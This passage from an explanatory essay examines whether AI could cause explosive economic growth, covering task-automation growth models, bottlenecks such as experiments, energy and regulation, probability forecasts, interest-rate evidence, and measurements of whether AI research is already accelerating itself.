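Better machines can't raise output above these figures, but the cap rises whenever machines take over another task. Growth therefore depends on how fast people's share of tasks shrinks. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, Aghion and colleagues find that growth eventually settles at that percentage divided by (1 − elasticity). With an elasticity of 0.5 and a constant workforce, taking over 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives annual growth of 2%. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over 15% of the remaining tasks a year, which would halve people's share about every four and a half years.

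In one of their simulations, machines end up doing almost everything, but workers earn about two-thirds of all income. What machines make becomes so cheap that most spending goes to the few tasks that people still do. The simulation assumes that society can build machines fast enough for all the newly automated tasks. If automation advances faster than investment, machines become the scarce input instead of people.

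The same reasoning applies to research. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 5% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 10% a year. At the American estimate of φ, technology would improve by about 3.2% a year without any more people, compared with the 1.4% that the past growth of American research effort would support. But if a fixed fraction of tasks stays with people forever, growth can't explode.

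### What past automation implies

In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how fast machines have taken over tasks from people. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines did each one in different years. By this measure, people's share of the tasks in American private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or by about 1.7% a year, a pace that halves it every 40 years. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, that decline supports growth of about 2.4% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require people's share to halve about every three years.

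A company gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker, because it switches when the machine's cost has just fallen to the worker's. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

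These figures depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The history that Jones and Tonetti use to constrain their forecast is therefore uncertain too.

They also calculate what unlimited productivity in one part of the economy would do. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited productivity there would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3. In both calculations, the displaced workers and equipment again stay idle. If all of them could move to the other two-thirds of the economy and be equally useful there, the second gain would be nearly 80%, though it would still happen only once.

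Their full model lets automation produce ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. They run it at two speeds:

- **Past pace of private business.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.
- **Pace of the computer industry.** Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

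If some tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve.

The slow result is close to the point where growth explodes, which the model reaches when a measure of its overall feedback exceeds 1. At the past pace of private business, the measure is 0.95, assuming that capital's share of income settles at about 36%. With the other values unchanged, a share of 38% would raise the measure above 1, and capital's share was already 42% in 2023. At 0.95, growth would very slowly approach 19% a year, but only if population keeps growing by 1% a year. If population stopped growing, the same formula would give no lasting growth.

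Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their different views of weak links. In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows. (The post gives 13% as the paper's fastest figure for 2040, where the March 2026 draft has 9.6%.)

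They also disagree about what evidence a forecast should start from. Jones and Tonetti list Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments and Epoch AI's 2025 model, GATE, among works that highlight the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates both production and research. They describe these works as showing theoretical possibilities and prefer to start from measured automation. Measured automation is a reasonable starting point if AI will spread the way earlier machines did, but a poor guide if one system can learn many of the remaining tasks at once, because no past machine could do that.

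### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021), Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive growth was already on its way. He defines an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year, a lower bar than infinite output. In his model, this can happen only if computers and software readily replace other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become extreme.

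He ran six tests on American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital readily replaces labour | Unclear, since the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but it would dominate only after more than a century |
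| Statistics hide rapid productivity growth outside the computer industries | No |

He uses 80% as a marker because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point.

Jones and Tonetti provide newer figures for some of these signs, and none of them suggests that a singularity was approaching. Capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A straight line through those two years reaches 80% around 2120, somewhat later than Nordhaus's date. Computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% at its peak around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below Nordhaus's figure.

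But the tests can only detect a process that has already begun. They measure how well past machines replaced people, and a machine that could do a whole job might replace people much more readily. Early data may also look the same whatever happens later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or some tasks always need people. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that the computers of recent decades were not producing explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do research.

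### Research that needs more than thinking

Some research takes time however much thought goes into it, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for two years. If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two of waiting, instant thinking would make it only five times as fast.

Waiting limits total progress less than it limits one project, because laboratories can run many projects at once. If each doubling of technology needed two years of tests before the next could begin, technology could still improve by 41% a year. The delay would rule out a singularity but not explosive growth.

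Equipment may be a tighter limit, unless extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, as Davidson and Houlden assumed. Whitfill and Wu set up a test of this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their model, research effort depends on computing power for experiments and on cognitive labour, which people or AI can supply. Whether progress can speed up without more computers depends largely on how easily cognitive labour can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution between them.

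The next table uses the same kind of formula. It multiplies thinking by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, and leaves experiments unchanged. It gives the two inputs equal weight at the start and does not account for duplicated work.

| Elasticity between thinking and experiments | Research effort with 900 times the thinking | Highest possible research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
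| 0.8 | 8.2 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1.25 | 88 times | No limit |

An estimate therefore has to be quite precise to be useful. The results for 0.8 and 1.25 differ more than tenfold, but the short history of AI research may not provide enough data to tell those two values apart.

What counts as one experiment also matters. More efficient software lets a company repeat an old experiment on fewer computers, so the same computers can run more experiments each year. But if researchers learn mainly by testing models as large as the newest ones, experiments grow along with the models, and better software helps much less.

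What would limit growth instead is still an open question among economists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, computing power for training and running AI, human labour and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks. It also cites an argument that data will not be a bottleneck, because most improvements in algorithms make better use of existing data.

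*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and focuses on research tasks that only people can do. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more of the work that AI already does, while greater capability leaves fewer tasks for people. Because the tasks are weak links, the ones left to people hold back overall progress, and greater efficiency alone eventually stops helping.

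The idea production function gives a rough measure of how much capability would have to improve. Suppose that each 1% improvement in technology reduces the share of tasks only people can do by μ%. If λ is 1 and people are the limiting input, progress accelerates when

μ / (1 − elasticity) > 1 − φ

With an elasticity of 0.5 and Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for the returns to software research, progress would accelerate only if μ were above about 0.42. This means each doubling of software efficiency would have to add enough capability to automate at least a quarter of the tasks that only people could do until then. If it automated fewer, progress could still continue, but not at an increasing rate.

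Even if experiments limit AI research, society can build more computers and laboratories. A fixed stock of equipment seriously limits a company over a year or two, but it matters much less for an economy that can invest over decades.

### Energy, materials and the speed of building

Roodman ran a simulation in which production uses up natural resources. The resources start out plentiful, and sunlight slowly adds to them. The extra resources make the economy take off a thousand years earlier than it would without them. The much larger economy then uses resources faster than sunlight can replace them, and output collapses almost immediately.

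Resources have a weight of only 0.1 in Roodman's equation for output. With the other inputs unchanged, losing nine-tenths of all resources would reduce output by only about a fifth, and halving output would take a loss of 99.9%. Losses that large can occur in the simulation because each unit of output keeps doing damage at a fixed rate, even when few resources remain. Real societies can change their methods as a resource runs short. Roodman gives the example of switching to cleaner energy and using it to purify water and store carbon. He therefore takes the simulated collapse as a sign that the economy may be unstable, not as a forecast. The simulation also shows that a model can match past acceleration without predicting infinite output.

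Nordhaus answers the energy objection by arguing that technology can greatly reduce the energy each task needs. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 150 kilowatts. A modern desktop uses about 75 watts, and the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. But computing is an unusually favourable example, because lifting cargo or melting steel requires a minimum amount of energy regardless of design.

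Suppose society could obtain at most a thousand times as much energy as it uses today, and each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy. The economy would reach the limit in about 234 years at 3% growth, or 26 years at 30% growth. Energy would eventually cap output but would still allow a quarter of a century of explosive growth. It could slow growth much earlier if new power stations took a long time to build.

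Construction time limits the growth rate. Suppose machines ran a complete industrial system, from mines to chip factories, and used it to build a copy of itself. If the copy took three years, output could grow by at most 26% a year. Growth of 30% would require a copy about every two years and eight months. The slowest part to copy limits how fast the whole system can grow, since doubling the number of chip factories achieves little without twice as much electricity. Faster copying is physically possible, because some bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, but nobody has built an industrial system that works this way.

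### Investment, regulation and demand

Society also has to pay for new machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that it invests 20% of output, that its machines are worth two and a half years' output and that 5% of them wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by

20% / 2.5 − 5% = 3% a year

For the stock to grow by 30% a year at the same cost, society would have to invest 87.5% of its output, leaving very little to live on. Cheaper or more productive machines would help much more than saving more. If the economy needed machines worth only about seven months' output, investing 20% of output would give 30% growth. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Buildings and power lines, which an economy of machines would also need, have not become cheaper as quickly.

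Regulation can create weak links. A law that reserves certain tasks for people caps output, as in the example where machines could do only nine-tenths of the tasks. To limit GWP for long, such a law would have to apply almost everywhere. Suppose countries that produce a tenth of world output allow full automation and grow by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After a little over nine years, the faster group would produce half of world output. International agreements or control over essential supplies, such as advanced chips, could prevent this.

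Slow approval of new products is a smaller obstacle if regulators can review many applications at once. If each product takes two years to approve, the first arrives two years late, but later ones follow as quickly as companies invent them. A regulator that can review only a fixed number of products each year would be a much larger obstacle, because the queue would keep growing.

Growth also depends on what people want to buy. Suppose people spend half of their money on information goods, which firms produce 20% more efficiently each year, and half on handicrafts, which they produce 1% more efficiently each year. Total consumption at first grows by 10.5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the falling price of information goods reduces their share of spending to about 15% after 20 years, and growth drops to about 3.9%.

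Nordhaus looked for this effect in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose some of their share of spending, but he estimates that these shifts slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, since its prices fell while its share of spending rose. Demand has therefore been a minor limit so far. It could become a larger one if AI made most goods very cheap and people spent their extra income on things they wanted other people to provide, such as care or live sport.

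The following table compares the limits, some of which could apply at the same time.

| Limit | Effect on acceleration | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that machines can't do | Delays it while machines take over the remaining tasks, and prevents it if some always need people | AI may take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did |
| Experiments and equipment | Caps the gain from extra thinking if the elasticity is below 1 | Better software makes experiments cheaper, and output can pay for more equipment |
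| Waiting time | Caps the growth rate, possibly at a high level | Laboratories can run many projects at once |
| Energy and materials | Caps the level of output and could cause a collapse | Explosive growth could last for decades before reaching the cap |
| Time and cost of building machines | Caps the growth rate | Cheaper machines and faster construction raise the cap |
| Regulation | Delays it, and prevents it only if the rules apply almost everywhere | Countries with looser rules would soon produce most of the world's output |
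| Demand | Slows growth as spending moves to goods that improve slowly | Such shifts have had little effect so far |

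## Turning the result into a forecast that can be checked

A growth model can calculate what would follow if machines took over research and production, but not how likely that is. To estimate the likelihood, someone has to judge how likely each of the model's conditions is. The conditions are that AI becomes able to replace researchers and most other workers, that society invests enough to build and run the machines, that no bottleneck holds output down for long, and that governments let companies use AI widely.

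### From conditions to a probability

In 2021, Davidson estimated the chance of explosive growth by 2100 from judgements of this kind. He used a strict definition for the purpose: a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which GWP per person grows by over 30% a year. Ten years of such growth would make the average person nearly 14 times richer. His main judgements were:

- a 45% chance that by 2080 someone develops a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely
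- an 80% chance that AI of this kind would cause explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way
- a 75% chance that nothing unforeseen would prevent it

Their product is 27%. He adds a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI and rounds the total to about 30%. He admits that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%, and he is confident only that the chance is above 10%. In a forum discussion, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he adds that the figures assume civilisation doesn't collapse first.

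The 45% is the most out of date of the three judgements. It rests mainly on a study by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra of when the necessary computing power would become affordable, and it predates ChatGPT. But someone who thinks a virtual worker is 90% likely by 2080 would still get a total of only 54% if they kept the other two judgements. Davidson did very little research on the unforeseen obstacles that the 75% allows for, so better evidence about weak links could change the total substantially.

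Multiplying is correct here because each judgement assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Estimating each condition separately and then multiplying would be wrong, because the conditions share causes and so tend to hold or fail together. For example, AI that could replace researchers would attract investment and could help to design robots for the remaining tasks. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of four conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying the four overall chances gives about 6%, but the correct chance that all four hold is about 33%.

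Some conditions may instead make others less likely. For example, the faster AI improves, the more likely governments and voters are to restrict it. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How a small chance changes a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects income per person to grow by 2.1% a year in the 2090s, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. She then gives some weight to a model in which growth reaches 30%.

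| Weight on the accelerating model | Median forecast | Average forecast | Chance of growth of at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.1% | practically none |
| 5% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 10.5% | 30% |

A weight of 10% hardly changes the median, but it gives a one in ten chance to an outcome she had treated as impossible. Two people can therefore agree on the most likely growth rate while assigning very different probabilities to explosive growth.

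The 2.1% and 1.1 points come from a 2018 survey in which experts forecast average growth in income per person up to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson points out that this is technically compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth, although he doubts they had this in mind. Nobody asked them about outcomes less likely than 10%. The survey included growth rates for the 20th century but not the acceleration before it, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

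*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a newer survey from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the same weakness as a guide to explosive growth. It covered 560 people between October 2025 and February 2026: 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists and AI company employees gave the same median, but they may still disagree about the chance of much faster growth.

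Other forecasts concern AI itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 survey about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it. It also cites a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | Explosive growth beginning before 2100 | About 30% | Chain of personal judgements |
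| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | Explosive growth if AI can broadly replace human labour | Plausible, but not with high confidence | Review of the arguments |
| Survey on effective compute | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (accurate forecasters) | Median answers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2025–2026 | Growth of American output | 2.5% a year | Median answers |
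| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% | Personal judgement |

Clark's estimate about 2028 and the economists' estimates of American growth could both be right if AI that builds better AI takes many years to change the rest of the economy.

### What interest rates imply

Investors also reveal what they expect through the prices they pay. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if people expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and some reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. A simple textbook version is

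real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1% and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Actual rates have been far lower. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that on 10 May 2023 real rates were 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for 30 years. It treats the one-year rate as strong evidence against human-level AI within 20 years, but that rate covers only one year of expected growth. Chow and colleagues use rates for 30 to 50 years and conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it.

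Low long-term interest rates are good evidence that explosive growth isn't nearly certain, but they are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of it. Suppose a bond pays out only after 30 years. If explosive growth happens first, the bond's owner will already be rich and the payment will be worth little to her. At worst it will be worth nothing, so in the simple model a 10% chance of explosive growth lowers the bond's price by at most 10%. That raises the yearly interest rate over the 30 years by at most about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by at most 2.3 points and a 90% chance by at most 7.7. Davidson's 30% chance is even harder to detect from interest rates, because it covers the whole period to 2100 and much of it may fall after the bond pays out.

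The level of interest rates also depends on government borrowing, ageing populations and much else, so changes on days with AI news may be more informative. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news for AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that such news should raise yields.

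According to an abstract of an earlier version, in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the falls suggest that investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Kung and Paron question this pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Uncertainty could also explain the falls, since workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.

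Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brought new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to buy them. Until economists agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates, we can't learn much from the test about when transformative AI will arrive.

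### Whether AI research already sustains itself

The loop between AI and AI research is easier to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) is by Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and eight colleagues. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition is

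return to research × research effort gained from better AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the r from the calculations about AI software. Cunningham and his colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. An algorithm is twice as efficient if it can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

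They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop can therefore sustain acceleration only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if they were right, which is very unlikely according to the paper, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

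The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table recalculates the threshold for different estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
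| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. A lower productivity figure would restore the paper's conclusion. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling spread over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the fourfold gain had all come with the last eight points, each point would have added about 17%, and the loop would already have passed the 15% threshold. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising. The calculation also leaves out the extra computers companies can buy with revenue from better AI, which would make acceleration easier. In a note on the work, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and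 rapid acceleration.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to count and publish. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the number of lines of code added to the company's software per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

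An eightfold rise in code produces a smaller rise in progress because coding is only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast. The gain is smaller still if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same task. The fourfold productivity figure covers more of the job, but it comes from staff estimates of how much Claude helps them.

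Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is closer to what the loop requires, because choosing what to try next could remain a weak link in research. But the win rate doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Such spending suggests that OpenAI expects AI to be useful in research, but the company could double it without making any more discoveries.

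The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a more direct measure of results. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to buy about a 4% gain at the human price. By then, AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest. The six models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so few easy gains were left.

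Even a real gain may happen only once. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the apples they can reach. Progress is rapid at first, then slows when only the high apples remain. For example, if a program uses half of a computer's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, reducing one process's use to zero only halves the total.

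Researchers would have to compare several generations of AI to distinguish a single rise from acceleration. If each equal step in ability adds a larger percentage to research effort than the last, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If the second step adds much less than the first, the AI has probably already made the easiest gains.

### Signs in the wider economy

AI research could accelerate for years without much effect on world output. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and these skills are also useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore think acceleration in a narrow set of abilities is more likely in the near term than acceleration across the whole economy.

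The effect on ordinary firms still seems small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. Output statistics miss some of the benefits, because people value chatbots at considerably more than they pay. But these unpaid benefits don't provide the revenue needed for a loop in which output buys more researchers.

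Investment in AI is weak evidence that the loop has closed. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still provide most of the money for their research and computers. That funding depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it could stop if the returns disappoint. The following measurements would give better evidence.

| Measurement | Recent estimate | Evidence that the loop is closing |
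|---|---|---|
| Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9%, probably too high | Above about 15%, and rising with each generation |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Improves 2.5- to 10-fold a year | Faster improvement without faster growth in staff or computers |
| Total research input | Staff grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold | Revenue from AI pays for most of the growth |
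| Firms' productivity | Nine in ten executives report no effect | Large gains across many industries |
| World output | Grew by roughly 3% a year in 2019–2025 | Growth rises above the 5% of the 1960s and keeps rising |

World output would probably be the last of these to change. An industry that produces 0.1% of world output and grows by 40% a year, while everything else grows by 3%, would take about 11 years to add one percentage point to world growth. Davidson therefore expects the first signs to appear in the economic value of AI, then in statistics for information technology, and then in national productivity figures. In 2021, the lack of clear early signs made him somewhat sceptical of explosive growth before about 2040, but hardly changed his estimate for the second half of the century.
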